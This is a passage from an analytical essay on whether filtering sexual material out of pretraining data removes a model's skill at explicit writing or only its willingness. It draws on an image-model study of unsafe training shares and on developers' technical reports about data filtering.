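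If explicit fiction has far fewer special words and conventions than a science has facts, a model trained without explicit text should learn to write it much sooner than a filtered model learns biology. Suppose the genre has 500 of these elements and each story contains 20. After 100 stories, the model has learned 98 per cent of them. If a science has 100,000 separate facts and each article contains 20, the model has learned 2 per cent after 100 articles. These numbers are invented, and real models need repetition. Writing a good scene also involves more than learning a list.

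The prompt can also supply what is missing from the training data. The filtered biology models answered well when the prompt included the right passage, and the first page of an erotic story could give a model the vocabulary and style it lacks. This may be a more serious weakness for explicit writing than for biology, because a short sample contains much of the style but only a few of the facts.

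A request for a scene also tests willingness, which is clearly a propensity. Filtering would therefore probably make explicit writing rarer and less skilled, mainly by removing vocabulary and examples of the genre, but have little effect on a model's general readiness to comply. Its effects should also be much easier to reverse by retraining than they were for biology. If so, a tuned model's quick return to explicit writing is weaker evidence that the ability survived than an equally quick return of factual knowledge would be.

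### Evidence from image models

Studies of image generators have come closer to separating sexual material from other kinds of harm. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model on datasets in which 0, 1.2, 5 or 9.6 per cent of the images were unsafe, according to an automatic classifier. Each trained model then generated one image for each of 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe results in nine categories, including sexual content and nudity.

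The table gives the percentage of outputs the classifier flagged. The first three models trained on about eight million images and the last on one million. A model trained on more than eight million images with the same 9.6 per cent share had almost the same overall rate, 26.4 per cent.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Sexual content | Nudity | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
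|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.2% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 1.5% |

Safe prompts led to unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time whatever the training data contained, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. Exposure to unsafe images in training changed what the model produced when a prompt invited unsafe content, but did not make it produce such content by default. Base language models seem to behave similarly, since they rarely produce sexual text after a neutral opening.

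Sexual content and nudity depended on the training data more consistently than any other category. Together they made up 10.3 per cent of outputs after training with the most exposure and 5.1 per cent after training with none. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas hate depends more on the meaning of a scene. This supports the view that producing sexual material depends partly on knowledge.

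But removing every flagged image from the training data left half of the sexual and nude outputs. The researchers trace much of the remaining unsafe output to the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. The encoder had been trained on other web data, which they had not filtered. When they replaced it with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the overall rate of unsafe output from the model trained without flagged images fell from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent. The classifier will also have missed some unsafe images, so a share of 0 per cent doesn't mean that the model saw none.

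Image models are an imperfect comparison for language models because an image model trained on clean pictures can still receive sexual concepts from its encoder, which was trained on text about them. A language model trained on filtered text has no such second source, so filtering might work better for text. But sexual text may also be easier to assemble from innocent parts, because ordinary words can describe what an image model would have to show.

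The total number of unsafe images mattered less than their share of the data. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 per cent of outputs were unsafe when the training set had eight million images, and 26.2 per cent were unsafe when it had one million. If text works the same way, how often a model writes explicit text when a prompt invites it would depend less on the tens of billions of explicit tokens in a large corpus than on the percentage they represent. A small percentage of a huge corpus might still be enough to teach the model the genre.

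Friedrich and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which the classifier had flagged. Unsafe outputs rose in every model, including the one with no unsafe images in its original training, where the rate went from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. They suggest the models had become better at making realistic pictures. Nobody had trained these models to be safe, so the rise can't have been suppressed behaviour coming back. It might have been when Hawkins and colleagues saw toxicity rise after harmless training.

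### Sexual filtering in current models

Some developers already filter sexual text before pretraining. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model for businesses, describes how Cohere first removed websites known for sexual content or child sexual exploitation, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text, including more sexual content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists "not safe for work" material among the text that the model's developers filtered out. Both models then received safety tuning.

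Filtering explicit material out of pretraining data complicates the claim that safety training hides explicit writing. If a filtered model writes a poor scene, the cause may be that it never learned the genre, rather than safety training. If it writes a good one, the filter may have missed some of the material, or the model may have assembled the scene from romance and other ordinary text. An outside tester can't tell these cases apart without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a second pretraining run to make one.
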